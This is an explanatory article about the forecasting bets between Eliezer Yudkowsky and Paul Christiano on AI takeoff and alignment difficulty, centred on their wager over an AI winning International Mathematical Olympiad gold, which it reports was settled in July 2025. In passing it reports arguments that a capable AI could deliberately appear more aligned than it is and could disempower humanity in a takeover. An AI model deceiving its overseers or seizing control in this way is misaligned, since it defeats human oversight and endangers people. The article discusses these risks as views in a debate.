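# Public bets between alignment pessimists and moderates, and what their outcomes show

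## Who was arguing, and about what

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what their developers intend. The people who study it disagree widely about how hard it is to make very capable systems do this reliably. Since 2021, some of them have tried to make parts of the disagreement precise with bets and dated forecasts. In the best-known case, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano each published a probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky won the bet, having given the higher probability.

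Pessimists such as Yudkowsky worry about AI and think alignment will very probably fail on the current path. Moderates such as Christiano worry too, but think alignment is uncertain and may well succeed. If a pessimist wins a bet against a moderate, how much an onlooker should change their view of alignment difficulty depends first on what the two sides disagreed about, and mathematics was a small part of that.

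### How hard is alignment?

Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), now in Berkeley, California, and has written about the dangers of superhuman AI since the early 2000s. In June 2022 he set out his case in a list of "lethalities", a later version of which is MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He says there that he would accept a powerful system that carried out one huge engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, even if its values were imperfect and nothing about it had been proved. He thinks present techniques are not on course to deliver even that. He expects that people would solve the alignment problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

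Yudkowsky argues that developers get no retries. They can only safely train a system while it is too weak to do great harm, so whatever good behaviour they instil has to carry over to a much more capable system, in situations that training never covered. Some problems may not appear until then. For instance, a weak system cannot deliberately make itself look more aligned than it is. A bad enough mistake on this "first critical try", as he calls it, would leave nobody to learn from it. He thinks waiting would not help much either, because he estimates that two years after the leading group became able to destroy the world, five more groups would be able to as well.

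Christiano ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, where he worked on training models from human judgements of their output, and then founded the Alignment Research Center. His reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), opens with a long list of agreements. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that no current plan for alignment is likely to work without many changes along the way.

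He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much anyone can learn before the critical try. He agrees that developers must get that one right, but he expects earlier experiments and failures to teach them a lot about how to do it. Researchers can already study toy versions of alignment failures. He also expects AI systems to speed up alignment research, along with everything else, well before they can overpower anyone. And he thinks people will be able to check proposals they could not have come up with themselves, as they do in most fields of research. Yudkowsky grants that weaker systems will yield plenty of information, so the two disagree less than the rhetoric on either side suggests. Their dispute is mostly about whether lessons from weak systems still hold for strong ones.

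Christiano argues that Yudkowsky is confident largely because of his own experience of working on alignment, while society as a whole has put very little effort into the problem. Christiano concludes that "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is".

A moderate can still put high odds on disaster. In April 2023 Christiano gave a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* turns these figures into diagrams. The other 24 points have little to do with alignment. Christiano assigned 9 to mass death by other routes, such as more destructive wars, and 15 to things like a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments made in a hurry. Pessimists also have reasons besides the difficulty of alignment. In a December 2022 debate with Christiano, Gabriel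 Alfour, of the company Conjecture, said he was pessimistic because AI developers are in a race to the bottom, little time is left, and alignment is hard in ways that people are bad at dealing with. A treaty that slowed the race would improve Alfour's odds without making the technical problem any easier.

### The argument about takeoff

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in writing in 2021, mostly about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Both expected transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, but they disagreed about what the years before it would look like. In a "hard" or "fast" takeoff the change is abrupt, while in a "slow" or "gradual" one it comes after years of large, visible effects.

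In a 2018 essay, Christiano made his side's view testable by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. In a 2021 dialogue with Yudkowsky, he put current growth at 3–4% a year, which doubles output in roughly twenty years. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring faster world growth than anyone has ever seen. It counts as slow because people would have some years to notice. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

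Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. If a company can raise the money to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier another company could have raised half as much to train one that would only transform it, and would have wanted the profits. He thinks big jumps happen mainly in areas where few people are working and the easy improvements haven't been made yet, and that progress gets smoother once an industry is spending billions.

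Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but argues that they need not matter much. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, yet chimpanzees have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. A nuclear pile just below the critical point is almost the same as one just above it, but only the second sustains a chain reaction. He also doubts that weaker AI would be allowed to have much effect on the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day gains little if regulators then take years to approve it. For both reasons, he thinks the large economic effects that Christiano expects may never come.

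Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or run an industry, whereas AI developers will try to make their systems useful from the start. This is reasonable, but it only removes a piece of evidence for jumps. Yudkowsky replied that it gives no positive reason to expect a system useful enough to double the economy to arrive years before one that can end the world.

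Christiano and Yudkowsky stated their difference most precisely a week later, in a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on AI forecasting at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. They used "foom" to mean an AI improving itself explosively. Both men agreed that an AI able to foom in two hours would come after one able to foom in two years. Christiano thought the slower one would come years earlier and so would finish first. Yudkowsky did not think it was clear that the gap would be even two years.

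They also disagreed about how takeoff relates to alignment. Christiano called the alignment worry "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed", though he thought a fast takeoff would make early preparation more valuable. Yudkowsky traced much of the danger to AI whose impact would be too strong and too sudden for anyone to adjust it. Evidence about takeoff is therefore more relevant to alignment on Yudkowsky's view than on Christiano's.

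Takeoff became the subject partly by chance. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had just had a long conversation with Yudkowsky, asked him to respond to Christiano's essay. Yudkowsky did so in a live chat on 14 September 2021, and Christiano joined him that evening. MIRI (2021) published the transcript on 22 November as part of a series of such conversations. The last was between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. The dispute over takeoff was older. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* begins its account in 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual AI revolution.

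But takeoff was also easier to test than alignment, because Christiano had placed the disagreement in what happens before superintelligence, which people can check. Yudkowsky forecast that the first critical try at alignment will fail, and if he is right, nobody will survive to score the forecast.

### Why both sides wanted bets

Much of the argument in the transcripts relies on analogies, from primate brains to the atomic bomb. Each man thought the other was fitting his story to events after the fact. They kept returning to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky saw it as a shock that people who reasoned like Christiano had failed to predict. Christiano saw it as roughly what happens when a large lab spends a lot of money on a problem that had mostly attracted lone programmers.

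Yudkowsky complained in the conversation with Christiano and colleagues that "trend lines permit anything", because people look into the past and find a line that fits what happened. He asked whether Christiano was on record as having predicted AlphaGo's win, and Christiano went to search his old comments. Christiano complained in turn that Yudkowsky kept saying events had surprised people like Christiano, but would not say in advance what ought to surprise them next.

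Both complaints had some merit. Christiano took his Go trend from a graph drawn in 2014, before AlphaGo, so he had not invented it afterwards. But during one conversation, his estimate of how far AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero was ahead of that trend went from about five years to about ten, and this kind of flexibility worried Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not disagreed when expert forecasters gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee. Even the participants could lose track of who had predicted what. Cotra credited Yudkowsky with odds of more than two in three on doom by 2030, but according to a note added two months later, he had never given those odds.

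Christiano said that anyone who wants credit for later events has to "say something in advance". He offered to bet on almost any number Yudkowsky chose, and repeated the offer the next year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky was willing to bet in principle, if the question was narrow enough for his view to count against Christiano's answer.

People in these debates use the word "bet" for three different things. The first is a wager, in which the loser pays cash, as in the one between the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky on whether the world will end by 2030. The second is a prediction staked on reputation, in which people publish a probability before the event and the loser's credibility suffers, as with the IMO forecasts. The third is a retrospective comparison, which involves no stated probabilities. Someone judges whose old arguments fitted events better, as Yudkowsky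 did when he declared that AlphaGo and later systems had refuted Hanson's side of the 2008 debate.

Money is an awkward stake in a bet about the end of the world. Christiano pointed out that he would weigh each outcome by what a dollar would be worth in it, so his odds would not directly show how likely he thought each outcome was. He contrasted cash with "bayes points", informal credit for having given a higher probability to what then happened. A retrospective comparison avoids the problem with money, but it leaves the most room for the hindsight that both men complained about.

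The harder job was operationalisation, or rewriting a broad claim as a question with a date and a rule for deciding the answer. Yudkowsky and Christiano mostly agreed about the next few years. Yudkowsky said he did not know much about the time before the end, and that he would predict something like three more years of a chip trend by extending the line, as Christiano would. Only one side could win some of the clearest tests. Christiano would gain if AI pushed world growth to 10% in a year, but Yudkowsky could not win that bet until doom arrived. A bet on spending had the same problem. Christiano guessed that the whole effort to build TAI would cost around $10 trillion, and Yudkowsky conceded that spending on that scale would fit Christiano's picture perhaps twenty times better than his own.

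Yudkowsky asked what would make Christiano think he was living in the world Yudkowsky described. Christiano named sharp breaks in how performance improves with model size, and AI that looks very smart but adds little economic value. He admitted that these would be hard to turn into bets. Earlier in the same conversation, Yudkowsky had suggested a looser arrangement in which both would talk through what they expected over the next three years and somebody would review the transcript at the end. A correct prediction would count for neither of them if the other had agreed with it at the time.

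Yudkowsky's one general forecast for the nearer term was that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow skill to surpassing the best humans at it. This progression had already been faster in Go than in chess. Christiano thought it would take years rather than decades, and he wanted concrete numbers. He offered to forecast how long AI would need to get from "median high schooler" to "IMO medalist", and to let Yudkowsky bet against him.

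## How the olympiad bet was agreed

The olympiad came up again in November 2021, in the comments beneath the published transcript of the first dialogue. Christiano opened the thread by repeating his offer to bet, now on any topic in AI, science or technology. He wrote that he constantly saw apparent evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and more against it, and hoped that bets would correct for his hindsight.

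Yudkowsky and Christiano began by arguing about who should go first. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano write down what he expected over the next five years and collect credit for whatever came true. Christiano replied that he had already named several kinds of question and Yudkowsky should pick one. They tried commercial forecasts for a while. Christiano said he would be surprised if romantic chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky leaned towards the chatbots, but he had not studied self-driving cars and suspected that chatbots might already be earning that much in China. He thought the two of them were still "just drawing images about the future".

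### From theorem proving to a number

Theorem proving, the use of computers to find and check mathematical proofs, came up in the thread when Christiano mentioned it in passing. Yudkowsky noticed that he might be the more optimistic of the two about it, at least as a source of amazing demonstrations that make no money, and asked what Christiano thought a theorem prover would not be able to do within five years.

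Christiano cited the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that can win a gold medal at the olympiad. He thought it was "significantly more than 5 years away". His median guess was that in five years automated systems would solve about 10% of the shortlisted problems, not counting geometry and three-variable inequalities, which he considered easy for machines.

Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all by shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Existing algorithms looked odd to him, and he suspected that the field was missing a key trick, as Go had been before AlphaGo. He asked whether Christiano could later explain away such a win as the result of someone spending more money. Christiano said he could not, and that a win in 2024 would surprise him "at something like the 1% level". He admitted that he had not based this estimate on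 a trend line, because theorem proving was too young to have a useful one. He asked for Yudkowsky's probability and said that if it was only 2%, they should look for another question.

Another commenter pointed out that the pooled forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, gave the Grand Challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky answered that his probability was "at least 16%", double that figure, and that he would have to look into the subject before saying how much higher he would go. Christiano, who had not yet looked at any olympiad problems either, raised his own probability for 2024 to perhaps 2% and put the probability by the end of 2025 at under 4%.

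The 8% on Metaculus was for a slightly different event. The Grand Challenge's rules required the developers to release the AI publicly before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky did not want to lose because a company kept its model private, so he forecast only whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. He would accept a good score on past olympiad problems that the AI had not trained on as proof. Christiano did not care about the release condition, but he noted that it brought Metaculus closer to Yudkowsky than it seemed. He reasoned that anyone who built such an AI would probably not release it, so forecasters who gave 8% to one being both built and released ought to give a good deal more to one being built. Matthew Barnett, another participant, guessed that most of the forecasters had not noticed the condition.

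Yudkowsky doubted that Christiano, or anyone, could reliably rule out an advance four years ahead, and thought two years was about the limit in most cases. He had once asked a group of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that definitely could not be done within two years. Only one answered, choosing Winograd schemas, a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. AI passed the stated level the year after the deadline. Christiano said his horizon depended on how long and solid a trend he had to work from. He considered four years rather short in this case, because theorem proving had received so little money that somebody could easily spend far more on it.

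### Ten past contests

The olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three of them. Christiano, who had competed in 2008, recalled that bronze usually took three complete solutions and gold took five. He thought that simple automation with no deep learning could solve 5–10% of the problems, and that a fairly serious effort with somewhat better deep learning might solve 20–40%. That could be enough for bronze in a good year, so at Cotra's suggestion he made clear that his 4% estimate was for gold alone.

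He then went through the ten contests from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very impressive automated prover would do in each. Gold looked unlikely in four years (2013, 2014, 2016 and 2020), tough but possible in four (2012, 2017, 2018 and 2019), and possible in 2011 and 2015. He had underestimated how often four complete solutions were enough for gold, which would let an AI skip the two problems it found hardest. In 2011, for example, it could miss two and still win gold, and the two problems that people usually find hardest both looked solvable by brute force. In 2013 it could miss only one, and he thought two were too hard for it.

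Developers could also try again every summer. Christiano reasoned that if DeepMind or OpenAI tried seriously and won a bronze, the publicity might persuade them to put in more effort, and sooner or later they would get an easy year. He wrote that he felt bad about his 4% estimate and deserved to lose some points for it whatever happened. He raised his probability of a gold to 8% and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem, a harder feat.

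This revision cut the gap between the two men's estimates from a factor of four to a factor of two. Christiano had done the research that Yudkowsky had only talked about doing, and it moved his estimate towards Yudkowsky's. He also admitted that other people's higher estimates had probably influenced his new figure of 8%. Yudkowsky's 16% was his own first impression, before any adjustment for other people's opinions. He said that hearing Christiano's 1% had made him nervous and had probably lowered his overall estimate, but that the two of them should compare the figures they had reached before deferring to anyone.

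### The terms

In early 2022 OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved many problems from American school competitions and two from the olympiad, and said it hoped the work would lead to winning the Grand Challenge. In response, Christiano restated both predictions while there was still time to change them, in a February post titled *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet is whether an AI built before any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025 could win gold in that contest under the Grand Challenge's time limits.

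| Event, in any year from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medal | under 8% | over 16%, later exactly 16% |
| Solving the "hardest problem" | under 4% | no figure |
| Bronze or silver | about 20%, a loose guess | no figure |

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet what Christiano called "epistemic credit", not money. Christiano measured this credit by the ratio of their probabilities. That ratio would be only two to one if an AI won gold, so he invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability, which would earn Yudkowsky more credit if an AI did win. After they exchanged emails, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's prediction as "16% flat". Christiano also said in advance that Yudkowsky would get no credit for a bronze or silver, because Christiano had never said those results would surprise him.

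Yudkowsky had forecast the capability by the end of 2025, but the February terms required an AI built before the July 2025 contest. An AI finished that autumn would have fulfilled his forecast without meeting the terms, a difference that mattered later.

Christiano added the "hardest problem" because he believed the hardest olympiad problems, especially one-off puzzles that fit no standard method, would be very hard for machines, and gold was a poor measure of that. Among people, solving those problems correlates with winning gold, but a machine might win gold without solving any of them if the other problems happened to suit it.

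He would have preferred to choose the hardest problem after seeing each exam, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. The default was problem 6, the last problem on the second day. Problem 3, the last on the first day, would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (problems about counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. The rule thus favored combinatorics over algebra and disfavored geometry, which he thought a program could often solve mechanically.

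Commenters criticized this from opposite directions. One argued that the olympiad's problem-setters do not much care whether a problem is easy for a machine. Problem 3 in 2005, for example, was an inequality that a suitable program could prove in one line. This commenter thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest problem", as Christiano had defined it, than to win gold. Christiano conceded much of the point. He put the chance of a three-variable inequality being the hardest problem at 2–3% a year, or about 10% over four contests. If a serious effort would solve such a problem half the time, that alone gave a 5% chance, more than the 4% he had given for all routes combined. He kept his forecast at 4%. He said people could fairly mark him down if an AI won that way, though he would regard it as "a bit of a technicality".

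A former jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest reputed to be harder than the olympiad, thought Christiano's figure for gold was too low compared with his figure for the hardest problem. In 2015 the five easiest problems included two geometry problems that a program could solve by brute force and two others of types that often suit machines. A specialised system might have scored 35 of the 42 points while being nowhere near able to solve problem 6. Christiano agreed that this was quite plausible. Both objections point to the same weakness in the bet, that much of the result depended on which problems the organisers chose.

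Christiano would also have liked Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian position. One commenter thought most people working in deep learning would agree with Yudkowsky and give a probability above 16%, while Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would agree with him. If much of the field expected the same result as Yudkowsky, a win for Yudkowsky could not show that he had seen something the whole field had missed.

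### The bets they did not make

Yudkowsky pointed out in the comments that the olympiad question came up only after he had named several other events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. His three examples were the world economy doubling within any four-year period before the world ends, somebody spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model, and ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year.

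Christiano accepted only the first as a fair description of what he expected. He did not think many programmers would ever be paid $10 million. He did not expect a $10 trillion model until after humanity had faced the risk from misaligned AI, and he assumed that Yudkowsky also expected society to spend that much eventually. He thought they might still disagree about less extreme versions, such as training runs costing $1 billion.

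On growth, he countered with a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045, provided that both men agreed the cause was automation and not, say, recovery from a pandemic. Four years at 10% raise output by about 46%, so this was an easier target than doubling. As in September, the problem was how Yudkowsky could collect his winnings before the world ended. Christiano suggested declaring him the winner once the end looked too close to allow four years of growth, for instance if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He called it "kind of unsatisfying" to settle a bet right before the end of the world on somewhat arbitrary conditions.

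They had run into similar trouble in the dialogue over Codex, an OpenAI system that writes computer code. Yudkowsky proposed a bet that Christiano would win if Codex's income rose along a smooth exponential curve and Yudkowsky would win if it jumped. Christiano thought this might be unfair to Yudkowsky, because programmers would take time to adopt the tool even if it suddenly improved, which would smooth the curve. Yudkowsky added that competition could keep Codex's income far below the value of what it produced.

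Betting on trends in performance looked no better. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed betting on whether a basket of AI benchmarks would rise above its trends. Yudkowsky predicted that he would point to a trend he thought supported his view, Christiano would happily bet on the same trend continuing, and Yudkowsky would be left protesting that "that is MY trend".

Two ideas from that conversation came closer to becoming bets. One was whether a computer would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before AI had much effect on the economy. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of an automated proof before sustained world growth of 7% a year, and thought Yudkowsky might be above 90%. But Yudkowsky's confidence came mostly from expecting that such growth would never happen. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at perhaps 65% if the end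 was fairly distant and 40% if it was about five years away. Christiano then said that a proof would not surprise him much, and they dropped the question.

The other idea bore directly on their disagreement about takeoff. Christiano said he would be surprised if a single clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing. Transformers, the neural-network design behind modern language models, had easily exceeded that when their inventors first tested them on translation. Christiano estimated that they were equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing for English to German and a tenfold increase for English to French. He counted this as evidence against his own view, but expected such gains to shrink as fields became crowded. Yudkowsky expected more gains of that size.

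A bet on how AI itself improves would have been a far better test than one on a mathematics contest. Christiano agreed that it would be "a significant strike" against him if DeepMind matched a rival's translation system the next year with a tenth of the computing. But Yudkowsky doubted that companies would publish the figures needed to check, and Christiano worried about how to decide which fields were crowded enough to count. They planned to follow up later, but no such bet appears in the February post.

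### Why close calls were so rare

In the November thread, Barnett suggested choosing an event to which Yudkowsky gave more than a 50% chance and people on Christiano's side gave less, such as an AI reaching some lower rank at the olympiad. Yudkowsky replied that it would be "hella difficult" to find anything in the next five years to which he gave 75% and Christiano 25%. He said he could rarely get above 75% on anything that wasn't obvious to everyone. He wanted to start small, with a crawl, "and then maybe a small portfolio of crawlings".

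Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, suggested that Yudkowsky spreads his probability over a wide range of outcomes, including sudden leaps in areas like theorem proving. Someone who expects steady progress and gives a huge advance a 16% chance would normally give a medium-sized one a much higher chance. Someone who expects sudden leaps need not, because the most likely outcome for any particular skill may still be little change. On this reading, someone with this view can offer only modest bets. Even if 16% is the right probability, they will lose about five such bets in six, and their advantage will show only over many questions. Yudkowsky also thought the disagreement would be more visible across a set of benchmarks than in any one of them.

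Christiano was willing to accept that the two views made the same predictions until very late, but in that case he did not think Yudkowsky should "claim credit for the worldview making great predictions". Yudkowsky's remarks about Codex show why this bothered him. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved greatly within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Such a wide forecast may honestly reflect his uncertainty, but almost nothing that happened to Codex could have counted against it.

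Both readings can be true. Bensinger's explains the size of the numbers, and a long run of bets at 16% against 8% could show whether Yudkowsky was right to expect so many surprises. Christiano's complaint concerns Yudkowsky's claims about what happens once an AI crosses some threshold of generality. Even a long run of bets would not test those claims, because they rule out very little beforehand. But such bets could not test much of Christiano's own view either. His growth forecast ran to 2045, and Yudkowsky complained in the conversation with Christiano and colleagues that Christiano's picture of smooth progress could not be falsified yet, because AI laboratories were not earning enough for its main predictions to apply.

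Christiano wrote in February that they had also looked for events Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too would risk being badly wrong. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

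## How the olympiad bet was settled

An AI first came close to gold in July 2024, when Google DeepMind tried two systems on that year's six problems. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check, solved problems 1, 2 and 6. AlphaGeometry 2, which handles only geometry, solved problem 4. The four complete solutions earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

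DeepMind took much longer than the contest allows. Commenters in *AI achieves silver medal standard*, an online discussion of the result, pointed to DeepMind's statement that one problem took minutes and the others up to three days. The quick one was presumably the geometry problem, which took 19 seconds. One commenter thought the time limit was a poor reason to discount the result, since DeepMind could have spread the search over more machines. Another replied that this argument would hold only if DeepMind had actually done so. The second commenter was right about the bet, because Christiano had adopted the Grand Challenge's time limits.

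People had also translated the problems into Lean by hand, which made some readers suspicious. Problem 6 asked contestants to find the smallest possible value of a number, and the Lean statement that AlphaProof proved already included the answer, 2. But Timothy Gowers, one of the mathematicians DeepMind asked to evaluate the solutions, explained that nobody had told AlphaProof what to prove. It had generated several hundred guesses, eliminated many of them with simple counterexamples, and then worked on a shortlist.

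Christiano had also given under 4% to an AI solving the "hardest problem". By default his rule counted problem 6 as the hardest, and AlphaProof solved it. But the rule used problem 3 instead if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That exception applied because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was a functional equation, which is algebra. AlphaProof failed on problem 3 and on problem 5, the other combinatorics problem. Without the exception, the time limit would have been the only reason not to count DeepMind's result as solving the hardest problem, which Christiano had considered less likely than gold.

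Christiano later called the 2024 result "a pretty good match" for what he had expected. His main worry had been that a fairly traditional theorem prover would be able to solve geometry problems, functional equations and the easier problems, and that the exam would happen to favor those skills. He thought those skills would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years.

### Whose deadline?

By then, many people were following the bet through a market on Manifold, a prediction site where people mostly bet play money. The creator of the market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, had promised to resolve it to "yes" if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, even if the other disagreed. Traders therefore had to predict what the two men would say as well as what AI could do. Manifold briefly ran a version with cash prizes, but closed it because the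 criteria were too loose.

The main problem was that the two men had set different deadlines. Yudkowsky had given a 16% probability to the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's written terms required an AI built before the contest. In early 2025 one trader wanted to run OpenAI's newest models on the 2024 olympiad problems and, if they got gold, ask the two men to declare the bet settled. Another objected that those models had not existed before the 2024 contest. Christiano answered on Manifold that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

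The second half of 2025 was still a problem, because solutions to olympiad problems appear online almost immediately and a model trained that autumn could easily have seen them. One trader described a case in which a company announces a gold in December and says it filtered the 2025 problems out of its training data. Nobody outside the company could check this, and only one of the two men had to accept the claim for the gold to count in the market.

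Another trader asked Yudkowsky how likely he was to rule on such edge cases. He replied on Manifold that it had been "a fairly noticeable debate", so he expected he and Christiano would work out how it had been settled from their own viewpoints. He hoped they would write this up in enough detail for the market to use. He did not say which deadline he would apply.

### Christiano's criteria

Shortly before the contest, Christiano posted a long comment on Manifold explaining how he would decide. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems for gold. He set these conditions:

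- The developers had to fix the system beforehand. The software had to be written, the computers had to exist, and somebody had to have chosen which version to run. A company could not build a hundred systems, or run one system a hundred times, and report whichever attempt got gold. It could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches within a single attempt.
- The system had 4.5 hours for each day's three problems. If a company would not say how long its system ran, and the design seemed to benefit from a great deal of computing, Christiano would assume that it had gone over the limit.
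- There was no partial credit. The AI could write in ordinary language or in a formal one. In ordinary language it could draft many proofs, but it had to choose one for scoring.
- People could translate the problems into a formal language, as DeepMind had done, provided the translation would not help a human contestant. If a problem asked for an answer, the AI had to find it.

He was more relaxed about grading. He expected companies to grade their own work and would accept the result if it looked defensible to him. If the grade was in real doubt, he would estimate the chance of full credit, assuming the AI had an effective team leader to argue its case. He would also assume that a company had not adjusted its system after seeing the problems if it made the attempt within a week and nothing suggested otherwise.

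Christiano acknowledged that both men had at first talked about a deadline at the end of 2025, but pointed out that Yudkowsky had not corrected the terms Christiano wrote down. He said he would have given a probability of 10% instead of 8% if the bet had allowed attempts at the 2025 olympiad paper until the end of the year. He would not love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory on a late attempt, "but it's not crazy", though he thought it would mean they had been predicting different events.

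Christiano had the stronger case for his version of the bet's terms, since he had published it in February 2022 and invited changes. But Yudkowsky had stated his own version clearly and never withdrawn it. Christiano's probabilities for the two versions differed by only two points, but the choice of version could have decided the result if the first gold had come in October.

Christiano also wrote that public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He thought his final estimate was lower because he had overestimated the difficulty of problems in his own field and wanted to stay consistent with his first guess, but he did not think these were the main reasons he was now at risk of losing.

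### What traders thought

Soon after the market opened in 2022, one bettor pushed the probability of a win down from 58% to 40%, still far above either man's forecast. The market's probability stood at 69% after DeepMind's silver, and traders were placing large orders at 70% and 72% that autumn. It reached 85% in early 2025, as OpenAI's new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made a gold medal seem close. It was still 82% in the spring.

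The price then fell by about half. It was 45% around the time of Christiano's long comment, and a participant in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a discussion from that July, put it at about 40% just before the news. Some of the fall may reflect Christiano's insistence that the system be built before the contest, which made a late-2025 success less likely to count. The traders also had reasons to doubt the AIs. One pointed out on Manifold that leading language models had scored under 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, part of the selection process for the American team. AlphaProof had not shown that it could do combinatorics or finish in time, and DeepMind might not enter.

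People inside the labs were not sure either. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's attempt, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that a colleague asked him in his first week at the company when its model would get gold, and that he thought 2025 was "really unlikely".

### Gold in July 2025

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reproduced Wei's statement. An experimental language model took the exam in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former olympiad medallists, recruited by OpenAI, marked each proof independently and agreed on the scores. The model solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Of the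 630 students who competed that year, 67 won gold.

Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Its system, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, had solved the same five problems, also in ordinary language and within the time limit. Unlike in 2024, nobody had to translate anything into Lean. DeepMind had given the system good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints on how to approach the olympiad. The system could follow several lines of thought at once and combine them.

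DeepMind had arranged for the IMO's coordinators, who are the contest's official markers, to grade its answers, while OpenAI had not entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI's markers had experience of the contest but no official role in it. vEnhance, a coordinator in both years, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) that the organisers fix a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, setting out how much each kind of progress is worth.

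Some people at the olympiad thought even DeepMind's claim went too far. *IMO 2025* (2025), a personal account of the event, says that calling AI solutions "officially graded" is a misrepresentation at best, because consulting a few coordinators is different from a process that all the responsible officials have endorsed. But the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed DeepMind's 35 points and said the graders had found its solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. OpenAI's solutions were harder to follow, and Wei apologised for their style, but he published them so that anyone could look for mistakes.

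This argument did not affect the bet. Christiano had said he would accept a company's own marking if it was defensible, and there were two sets of five complete solutions.

### Tao's objection

The mathematician Terence Tao raised a broader concern about how the companies had run their tests. He asked people to imagine changing the rules for a team of students. The team leader might give them several days per problem, rewrite the questions in an easier form, or let them use textbooks and computer algebra. The students might work together, with the leader submitting only the best solution. If nobody found a good solution, the team might withdraw and leave no record of having taken part. Tao thought students who could not reliably win bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold with some of these changes. He said he would not comment on self-reported results when the companies had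 not disclosed their methods in advance, and that his remarks were not about any one result.

These are good reasons not to use the scores to rank the models against each other or against students, but they matter less for a bet on whether any AI could win gold. Both companies said they had kept to the contest's time limit and used the official problem statements, and Christiano's criteria allowed an AI to draft many solutions and choose one. Quiet withdrawals would have hidden failures, but Yudkowsky needed only one success. Christiano had said explicitly that one gold would count even if a hundred companies tried.

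Outsiders could not verify whether each company had fixed its system beforehand and run it only once, and even official marking of the proofs does not establish that. Christiano had decided in advance to give prompt attempts the benefit of the doubt, and both companies announced their results within a week of the first exam. The two rivals also reported the same result within days of each other, so if one had broken the rules, the other's gold would still have been enough to settle the bet.

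### Who won what

After OpenAI's announcement, the market rose to 93%. In the first reactions under Christiano's original post, one commenter thought the result did not yet meet the standards of the bet but was close to a win for Yudkowsky, and another thought it met Yudkowsky's looser wording about technical capability. A later comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that the market had resolved to "yes", "with Paul confirming".

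Christiano, who lost, confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the main prediction. Both systems predated the contest, so the two men never had to choose between their deadlines.

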